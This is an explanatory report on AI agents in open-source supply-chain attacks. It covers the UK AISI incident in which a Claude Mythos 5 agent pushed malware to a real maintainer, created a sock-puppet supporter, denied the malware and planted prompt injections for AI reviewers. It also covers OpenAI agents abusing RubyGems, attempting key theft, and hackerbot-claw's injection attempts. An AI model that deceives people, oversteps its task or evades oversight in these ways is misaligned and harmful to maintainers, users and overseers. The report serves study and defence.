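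The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well the model could break into simulated computer networks. But the project, its maintainer and the student who raised the alarm were all real.

### The wrong target

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. In the run that led to the campaign, Mythos 5 first tried methods that the rules allowed, but they failed. The instructions for that run mistakenly prohibited the intended route, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis.

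The agent then searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the name of a GitHub repository happened to match a keyword from the exercise's theme. The match led the agent to a second developer, whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's record of recent internet lookups. Neither developer was connected with AISI.

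Based on these coincidences, the agent planned to corrupt a program that the second developer maintained, wait for an automatic update to install the bad version on a machine inside the test network, and then take over that machine. The connection did not exist, so the plan could not have captured the flag, but it could still have harmed the program's real users.

### Thirty-four hours on one pull request

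SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent studied the public activity of the maintainer of a project called myNetwork, then opened a pull request containing malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have reached everyone working on the project and, through its releases, everyone who later downloaded the program.

The agent, a Claude model, also looked for ways around the maintainer's review. It emailed two developers, sometimes with malicious files, to try to get the GitHub credentials it needed to merge the change itself. It also posted a bug report on another of the maintainer's projects, with a hidden prompt injection meant to deceive the maintainer's copy of Claude Code. AISI found that none of these attempts worked.

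Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the pull request and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied it, changed the code and kept asking for a merge. It later claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing. The Hacker News counts three versions of the malicious code, with each new version replacing one that had drawn criticism.

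The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, a sock puppet. It posed as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, then used the first account to thank the second. Two supposed strangers had pressed Lasse Collin to hand over XZ Utils in much the same way.

It nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and that the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up the amount of text AISI had allowed it, which ended the run.

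AISI's incident report of 4 August 2026 says that a human maintainer caught the code and rejected it, and mentions a member of the public who tested some of it. SC Media's fuller account shows that Demir spoke up first, though he was a bystander whom nobody had assigned to review the change. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

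### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team quickly found the malicious pull request in the agent's activity, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI had missed it for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran.

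AISI notified GitHub and the people affected, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and changes to test design.

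### How often it happened, and under what conditions

The campaign took place in one of 122 runs. AISI was using seven models to compare an existing test network with a new one. AISI counted any action on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope as "unsanctioned".

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
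| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures don't reliably compare the two models. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The Hacker News adds that AISI has not established that the models worked under the same conditions.

The other eight Mythos 5 runs were less dramatic. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in five of them, the model expected an AI reviewer to check its code and tried to plant instructions for that reviewer. AISI also found that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge.

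Several of AISI's choices had allowed this. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. It also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

AISI correctly says that the public doesn't get frontier models under these conditions. However, iTnews points out that Mythos 5, which Anthropic provides to selected customers, lacks the filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those customers may therefore be using Mythos 5 in conditions somewhat closer to the test than AISI's remark suggests.

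AISI had also mistakenly given some agents working on the new, harder network the instructions for the old one, which made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent with the right instructions still took unsanctioned actions.

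Security expert Bruce Schneier is more inclined to blame the instructions. After reading the prompt that AISI had published, he concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. A reader of his blog pointed to a line in the prompt that told the models not to give up if their first approach failed.

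This fits the campaign against myNetwork fairly well, since nobody had listed its maintainer as off limits, but it doesn't fit everything. According to XenoSpectrum, ten Mythos 5 runs had the faulty instructions, and in seven of them the model tried to attack the part of the network that those instructions prohibited. AISI had meant the model to take this route, but the model was breaking the rules as it had received them.

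### Telling the model that the maintainer is real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had made them up for the exercise. If it really believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying part of the incident with the facts corrected.

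A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the system periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed the summary's misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the replies from the outside world, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

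The researchers also questioned the model separately, starting from the same edited summaries. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack, and did so in every sample even with all 16 clarifications.

Finally, the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. This clearly helped: Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples, where before it had attacked every time. Facts about who would get hurt had made no visible difference. With only 25 samples, the true attack rate under the prohibition could plausibly be from 3 to 31 percent. The researchers also note that such limits usually appear in an operator's instructions, where a model might take them more seriously than in a summary of its own work.

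Other models were inconsistent too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers also defined attacking broadly, to include preparing an attack. But the models that stopped usually left the earlier harmful material in place.

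### Reasons that all pointed one way

The researchers then looked at why Mythos 5 so often answered that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid and searched the models' answers for them. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested.

Mythos 5's most common argument, which the researchers found in 90 percent of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, which the model treated as bait planted by the test's designers. Many human developers have such a file because they use Claude to help write code. The model also argued that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools, that the maintainer merged changes within a minute or so, and that the test network had looked up popular internet services. In 12 percent of answers, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was fake.

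A real maintainer who works with coding agents can therefore look like a fake person to another agent, and more and more maintainers work this way.

All the invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless reasoning would presumably lead to errors in both directions. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. The researchers used a model to check the evidence in 25 of these runs. It judged that new information pointed against any link with the test in 18 runs and towards a link in only one.

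Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions seem to depend on whether they would let it finish the task. They suspect that training encouraged this by rewarding models for completing tasks, but they admit that their evidence for this is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They have much stronger evidence that the reasoning was one-sided.

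A monitoring program that reads an agent's reasoning to catch rogue behaviour may accept the agent's explanation that its target is part of a test. According to the researchers, Anthropic's analysis of another incident concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

### One hundred simulated scenarios

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which put the model in much the same position as Mythos 5 in July. Claude Opus 5 simulated the outside world. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not involved in the challenge.

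| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
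| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried it at least once, so the behavior in the July incident was not unique to Mythos 5. But the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, and the researchers had switched off the cyber filters here too, so the 60 percent rate is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary work.

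The reasons in the last column matter almost as much as the rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be too difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might go ahead. The rates for OpenAI's models are consistent with this, rising from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

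Opus 4.8's true rate may be higher than 8 percent, because it reasoned at such length that it reached its reading limit in 153 of its 200 runs. It had created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs and might have gone further with a higher limit.

In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, which they were. It may therefore have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already described similar behaviour in tests from before the model's release. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks as a failure, because they went beyond what the task allowed even inside the simulation. They also argue that a model's claim to be in a simulation should not excuse what it does; in July, Mythos 5 made the same claim about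 a real person.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the day AISI released its investigation. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each did its own analysis.

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos 5's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It was more lenient about the model going beyond its task, because the model had first tried permitted methods and the faulty instructions had made success nearly impossible.

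Anthropic also replayed the incident from different points in the transcript, without real internet access. Some replays included an edit indicating that real people were involved.

| Start of replay | What Anthropic measured | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Mythos 5 began the attack | 83% | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Mythos 5 stopped on its own | 2% | 5% |

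In Anthropic's early replays, a reminder about real people prevented most attacks, while AISI found that up to 16 such clarifications prevented none. This is probably because AISI's replays started later, when Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer and was about to submit the malicious code. Anthropic also found that information about real people had little effect by that point. Another possible reason is that Anthropic put its early edit into the model's own reasoning, which might carry more weight than a fact in a summary.

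Anthropic hypothesizes that an attack gains a kind of "momentum" once it has started. AISI's idea of motivated reasoning concerns how the model justifies what it does, and the two explanations can both be true. A model that has spent hours on an attack may produce more and more reasons to continue, which would fit AISI's finding that Mythos 5's invalid arguments increased over time. This suggests checking an agent's plan before it contacts anyone, because a correction during the attack may come too late.

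The organisations differ more on safeguards. Anthropic said the safeguards it uses with Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible for someone using Fable 5, but AISI tested a different setup. AISI puts more emphasis on containment, and argues that a test environment should prevent harm whatever the model does.

Neither organisation is neutral, because AISI ran the test that went wrong and Anthropic made and sells the model. Anthropic also listed several weaknesses in its method. For example, an AI model invented the outside world's responses in the longer replays, and AI classifiers judged many of the results, which people did not fully check.

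In August AISI said it planned to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the incident. By 23 October AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for this independent review. The review is separate from two other METR investigations. METR's August report was about OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's eight-week agreement with METR, announced in September, covered incidents in Anthropic's own testing and explicitly excluded the AISI case.

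### Better behaviour, or recognition of a test?

Anthropic's later models attempted these attacks much less often than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the later models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1 percent of runs.

One explanation is that the later models are better aligned. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped. The other explanation is that the later models noticed they were being tested and were careful for that reason. If so, they might act differently when they don't suspect a test.

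AISI has considerable evidence that the models recognised tests. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the reasoning of later Anthropic models did so far more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, Mythos 5's answers mentioned alignment testing 45 percent of the time, much less often than its successors' answers. The researchers also read some replays of the incident and concluded that suspicion of a test might partly explain Opus 5.5's good record.

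A model may be less willing to attack if it suspects that researchers are testing its alignment, but more willing if it only suspects that the maintainer is simulated. This may be why GPT-6 Astra attacked fairly often despite recognising that its surroundings were fake.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest that its models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from tests in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity. Awareness of a test seemed to shape the model's choices in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did, which is needed to separate the two explanations.

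Other results suggest that recognition doesn't explain everything and that better alignment hasn't solved the problem. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever started and delivered an attack. But when AISI replayed attacks that Mythos 5 had begun, both models often continued them. They may have learned to avoid starting an attack without learning to abandon one already under way.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a different set of simulations, run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. That is a much smaller reduction than the drop from 60 to 0.3 percent in AISI's scenarios, so the 0.3 percent figure should not be read as Mythos 5.1's general rate of misbehaviour.

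The improvement did not come only from training models to avoid this particular incident, because AISI already had access to Opus 5 when the incident happened in July, and Opus 5 later scored 1 percent. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to alignment. AISI's caution seems right, especially since OpenAI's rates rose from one model to the next.

### From 34 hours to 29 months

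The XZ Utils campaign lasted 29 months, about 600 times as long as the attack on myNetwork, but the AI agent behind the shorter attack did many of the same jobs. Without human direction, it chose a target, studied the maintainer, wrote code, changed its story when challenged and ran a second identity. Within a day and a half, Mythos 5 produced a supporter convincing enough to make Demir doubt himself.

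But Mythos 5 put malware in the pull request where it introduced itself to the project, whereas Jia Tan had first earned trust through years of honest work. The agent's approach was closer to that of the strangers who emailed the OpenJS Foundation in 2024, and it failed as theirs had.

No one has shown that an agent would do useful work for months while keeping a hidden aim and passing up many chances to act early, as a patient campaign requires. Mythos 5 had no reason to be patient because it was trying to finish a task before its text allowance ran out. Its poor judgement would also be a handicap. It spent 34 hours on a project that could not have helped it, and became more convinced of its mistaken belief as it went on.

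The incident suggests how an aim might outlast a single session. The system's summaries for Mythos 5 carried its plan forward, along with the false description of the maintainer as a persona. Separately, one agent left instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created, and later agents found and used them within a few days, without any human arranging it. A plan that lasts for days may not last for years, since errors in the notes could build up and platforms could close the accounts. GitHub suspended one of the agents' accounts during the test.

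One refusal also doesn't show that maintainers can generally resist such an agent. In this case, a suspicious student was willing to run the code safely and keep arguing. Without the student, Tomas might have reviewed the pull request alone on his one free evening, with two friendly messages assuring him that everything was fine. The agent's crude approach also made it easier to catch. A human attacker directing the same model could have chosen a more useful target and told it to be less pushy.

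In August, AISI saw no clear sign that agents were running such campaigns outside tests. In its most serious case, the agent was trying to capture a flag and targeted the maintainer only as a way to get it. The 34 hours are therefore a poor measure of how long an agent can keep up a campaign. Mythos 5 stopped when its allowance ran out, and when Anthropic replayed the attack from the middle or end, the model almost never stopped by itself.

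## What have agents and attackers using AI already done in public repositories?

In May 2026, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in two days. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used the registry and said that their tasks were benign. Earlier that year, a GitHub account that called itself an AI agent attacked the build pipelines of Microsoft, Datadog and several volunteer projects. Neither case was part of a test of supply chain attacks, although OpenAI's agents seem to have been in training at the time.

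### The RubyGems flood

The first packages appeared on 5 May, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). Most arrived on 11 and 12 May. On 12 May, RubyGems stopped accepting new users and described the traffic as a DDoS, a flood of requests that overwhelms a service. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team called it "a major malicious attack" and said that some of the packages carried exploits. The registry's staff removed more than 500 packages on 13 May and reopened sign-ups on 16 May.

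The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 in three hours on 18 June, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*.

Counts of the packages in the flood differ widely. Socket, a security company, studied a cluster of about 150 packages and named it GemStuffer. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts, at least ten times the 2,000 that Kitts and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's agents. Mend may have counted every version of each package, since Socket saw the same packages reappear under new version numbers, or other spammers may have been active on the same days. Nobody has published an explanation of the difference, so the 2,000 is best read as the part of the flood that the three researchers could link to the agents.

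SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* noted at the time that the target seemed to be RubyGems itself, not the people who install packages from it. The packages had names like "oaibootx8192", which hardly anyone would install by accident, whereas Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop used packages that developers already trusted. The known harm was four days without new users, many hours of work for the registry's staff, and strangers' code running on another site's servers.

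### What the agents seemed to want

The packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket's analysts, who did not know about OpenAI's agents, suggested that the packages might be spam, a trial worm or a deliberate test of the registry's defences. Their other guess, a data-collecting program that used RubyGems as free storage, was close.

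The agents apparently used the registry to reach the internet. A separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages and can run a package's code in the process. The agents published packages whose code ran on RubyDoc.info's servers and fetched the council pages. In June they tried similar methods to reach a dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

This explains why the packages gathered data that was already freely available, but the agents' methods were not harmless. They got around RubyGems' email confirmation to open large numbers of accounts. They also tried to steal users' API keys, which programs use in place of a password, through an unreported flaw in the registry's server. With those keys, they might have published new versions of real packages under their owners' names, which would have made this a supply chain attack rather than a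 nuisance.

RubyGems investigated and found no evidence that the theft had worked, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026). Kitts and colleagues say they don't know whether it worked. They also can't say why the agents tried, because they had only the published packages and not the reasoning the models wrote while making them. Muncaster's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (2026) dates the attempt to 12 May, the day RubyGems closed sign-ups. The agents may have wanted existing users' keys because they could no longer open accounts of their own, but that is a guess.

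One agent described its own code in a comment as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for Southwark's documents ("exfil" is short for exfiltration, or smuggling data out). The model may have used these words only because it learned to write such programs from security research, where they are common, so the comment is not necessarily an admission.

### How the trail led to OpenAI

Nobody outside OpenAI publicly connected the flood with its agents until September. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx published their report on September 11. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing the likely connection. Their evidence was circumstantial, and some of it was much stronger than the rest.

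The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them as entirely AI-generated. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence of who was responsible, since any attacker in 2026 might have a model write the code.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one had a contact address beginning with "openai". These details are more suggestive but easy to fake, as the forged "claude" commit at TanStack showed that same week.

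The best evidence came from another incident, also in May, in which agents given a timed task of looking things up on the web took over a little-used German wiki, asking one another for answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the packages uploaded in June requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this overlap the most convincing part of the case.

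He is right, though the 49 shared files belong to the small June batch. The packages in the larger May batch requested different files, mostly from British councils. The evidence linking them to the wiki is that the methods and the kind of material were similar. Without further evidence, a sceptic could have accepted the June attribution but doubted the one for May.

OpenAI then removed most of that doubt by telling Reuters that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information, apparently as part of a training run. RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. The two statements are compatible because a registry has records only of accounts and uploads, while OpenAI can check what its own agents did.

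OpenAI's statement confirms less than the headlines suggest. It does not give the number of packages or mention the attempt to steal keys. The attribution of both still comes from Kitts and colleagues.

It seems that OpenAI gave the agents an ordinary research task and that nobody told them to attack a registry. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack a registry either, although it had been told to break into something.

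### Four months of silence

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possibilities and considers both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the episode in its own records, even after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and gave it strong reason to look, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems.

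The silence may also have delayed the fix for the flaw in RubyGems' server. The agents tried to exploit it on 12 May, and the registry announced a fix on 22 July, after someone had found the same flaw independently. During those ten weeks, the only records of it may have been in OpenAI's logs and in many junk packages that nobody had a reason to study closely.

### hackerbot-claw

In the other well-documented case, the attacker wanted to be noticed. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for badly configured build pipelines and attacked the ones it found. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned open-source maintainers that the attacks were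 under way and rated the danger high.

Most of the attacks exploited automated jobs that processed a stranger's pull request before anyone had accepted it, a mistake TanStack's maintainers would later make too. These jobs had the project's own permissions, and the attacker sometimes had to add a comment to start them.

Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for StepSecurity, went through seven targets.

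| Target | What happened | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software in the Go language | Four attempts failed and two worked; the attacker stole a token that could change the project | Sharma, from the pipeline's logs |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | The attacker's code ran | Sharma, from the logs |
| A Microsoft project for AI agents | The attacker's code probably ran, since a step that should take milliseconds took over two minutes | Sharma, from the logs |
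| A Datadog security scanner | The first attempt failed and the second worked | Datadog |
| Ambient Code's platform | Claude, acting as reviewer, refused to cooperate | Sharma, from the logs |
| Trivy | The attacker stole a token and someone used it to take over the repository | Aqua Security |
| RustPython, a version of Python | The attacker's code ran | InfoQ |

The published counts of successes differ. Sharma gives "at least 4" of the seven in one place and at least six in another, and InfoQ (2026) reports five. The lower numbers probably date from earlier stages of the investigation. Six fits the individual accounts best, although the evidence for Microsoft's project is indirect.

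Only one of the six successful attacks, the one on Trivy, caused severe damage. Someone used the stolen token to hide the repository and delete years of releases, some weeks before TeamPCP's larger attack on the same tool. In the other five projects, the attacker's code ran in the pipeline but the repositories stayed intact. The theft from awesome-go could have been serious, because the stolen token could be used to merge changes into a project with more than 140,000 stars, but Sharma reports no sign that anyone did so.

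Datadog's own account is the most useful because it comes from a victim with full access to its logs. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an alert within seconds of the first malicious pull request on 27 February. That attempt failed because of an error, but the attacker submitted a corrected version eighteen minutes later, and it ran. The attacker added a branch containing a harmless change, but Datadog's rules for all its repositories prevented changes to the main code, and the job had no access to important secrets. Datadog merged a fix that afternoon.

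Hamsen and colleagues also recovered the account's activity from GitHub's records. From 27 February to 2 March, it opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments, across nine repositories. The campaign was small for an automated attack, since an ordinary script could have sent thousands of pull requests in that time. Its high success rate therefore seems to reflect careful selection of targets.

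### One AI agent against another

hackerbot-claw also tried to manipulate AI agents that worked for its targets. At Datadog it opened two issues with hidden orders for the copy of Claude that sorts incoming reports. At Ambient Code it replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with its own text, hoping that the AI reviewer would alter the project and post a false approval.

Claude refused all four times. It told Datadog's staff that the issues were an attempt to manipulate it, and it opened its review of Ambient Code's first pull request with a security warning. The second pull request disguised the orders as ordinary review guidelines, but Claude recognised those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

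Claude did better here than in Khan's tests of Cline's setup two months earlier. But hackerbot-claw's orders were blatant, and four refusals are too few to establish a rate. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts against a newer model, Opus 4.6, has about a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. Both projects had also restricted what Claude could do. Ambient Code's reviewer could read and comment on pull requests but could not change files, so Claude could not have vandalised the project even if it had followed the orders.

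Some of the attacker's instructions to Claude were pointless. The attacker asked it to label every open issue as reviewed by hackerbot-claw and to write a short, fun story about it. The attacker also tried to become an official owner of Datadog's code, but used a username that did not exist, so the attempt could not have worked even if Claude had obeyed.

### Was it really an AI agent?

The claim that hackerbot-claw was autonomous comes mainly from its own profile and project page. The profile named the model, and the project page described a catalogue of 47 kinds of weakness it searched for, along with a log of its recent successes. A person with a few scripts could have written all of this, and would have had an obvious motive, since an AI hacker attracts more attention, and perhaps more donations, than a human one.

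The account's behaviour gives the claim some support. It used a different technique for nearly every target, adapted quickly after failures, and seems to have read Datadog's instructions to Claude closely enough to tell Claude to ignore specific ones. The pointless orders also look more like a model's improvisation than a criminal's plan. But a human could still have chosen the targets and had a model write each attack. StepSecurity calls the account an autonomous bot throughout its article, but it sells a product that blocks such attacks, and the article argues that only automated defences can keep up. Datadog is more careful, and at one point refers to "the attacker (or the AI model embodying it)".

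It is also unclear who started the bot, or why. In the message it left on Trivy's front page, the bot claimed to have cancelled an overly powerful token for the project's own good. That claim is hard to reconcile with the deleted releases and with the suspicious file that the holder of the stolen token added to Trivy's extension for code editors. Either the bot counted these actions as research, or someone else also had the token.

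### What AI has made cheaper

The evidence from the two cases is clearest on searching for weaknesses. The flaws that hackerbot-claw exploited were well documented, and a patient person could have found them by reading each project's pipeline settings. Hardly anyone had the patience, which protected many badly configured projects. The RubyGems agents found a flaw that nobody had reported, apparently while working on the unrelated task of looking up council meetings. If models do this when attacking is not the task, a person who asks them for flaws can presumably get more.

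Retrying also takes little effort now. The account made six attempts on awesome-go over 18 hours, changing its approach after each failure, whereas a human attacker might have given up after the second.

The large number of packages at RubyGems is weaker evidence of AI's importance, because PyPI had a much larger flood in 2021, before coding agents existed. The models may have added variety, since each package could try something slightly different.

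These two cases provide almost no evidence about whether agents can write convincingly to people on a project. The agents at RubyGems wrote for machines, and hackerbot-claw made it obvious that it was a bot by signing its work with a robot and a lobster. The best evidence that agents can do this is still the false second reviewer in AISI's incident.

There is least evidence of AI carrying out the slow and social parts of an attack. Neither the RubyGems agents nor hackerbot-claw needed a maintainer's trust or tried to earn it with useful work, as Jia Tan did. Neither case involved anything like the fake company that fooled the maintainer of axios. Both were also bad at hiding. The agents put their maker's initials in hundreds of package names, and hackerbot-claw announced itself on its profile page. These clues are largely why people could connect the attacks with AI. An agent that used an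 ordinary name, made a few good fixes and kept quiet would not appear in this record even if it existed.

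## Do AI-written contributions leave maintainers more exposed?

Exhaustion probably made Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, easier for the attacker to win over. AI can now exhaust maintainers even when nobody intends harm, because a model writes a bug report or code change in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to check it.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Maintainers seem to merge most agent-written pull requests, though a smaller share than of human-written ones. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an earlier study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code for 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8 percent of them, but only 54.9 percent of those merged went in without further changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which compares several agents, found a merge rate of at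 most 68.2 percent at any stage of a project's development. Claude did best in that comparison, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' merge rates.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies in which agents' pull requests did worse than people's. One of them compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects, so the difference is hard to attribute to inexperienced users or unusually strict projects.

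A rejection does not always mean that the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 717 representative cases from a set of 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed. Only 35.7 percent of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2 percent conflicted with the project's workflow, and the remaining third had no visible reason for rejection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites evidence that reviewers abandon many agent pull requests, which may be a sign of overload.

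There is less good evidence on how much time maintainers spend reviewing agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical agent pull request was merged sooner than the typical human one in every month studied. But time to merge includes time spent waiting and excludes pull requests that maintainers reviewed and rejected. Early in the period, agents' changes were also more likely to be merged without review.

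### curl: from fake reports to too many real ones

Security reports take longer to check than most small code changes. Curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, has an unusually detailed public record of the ones it receives. It has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project almost every week.

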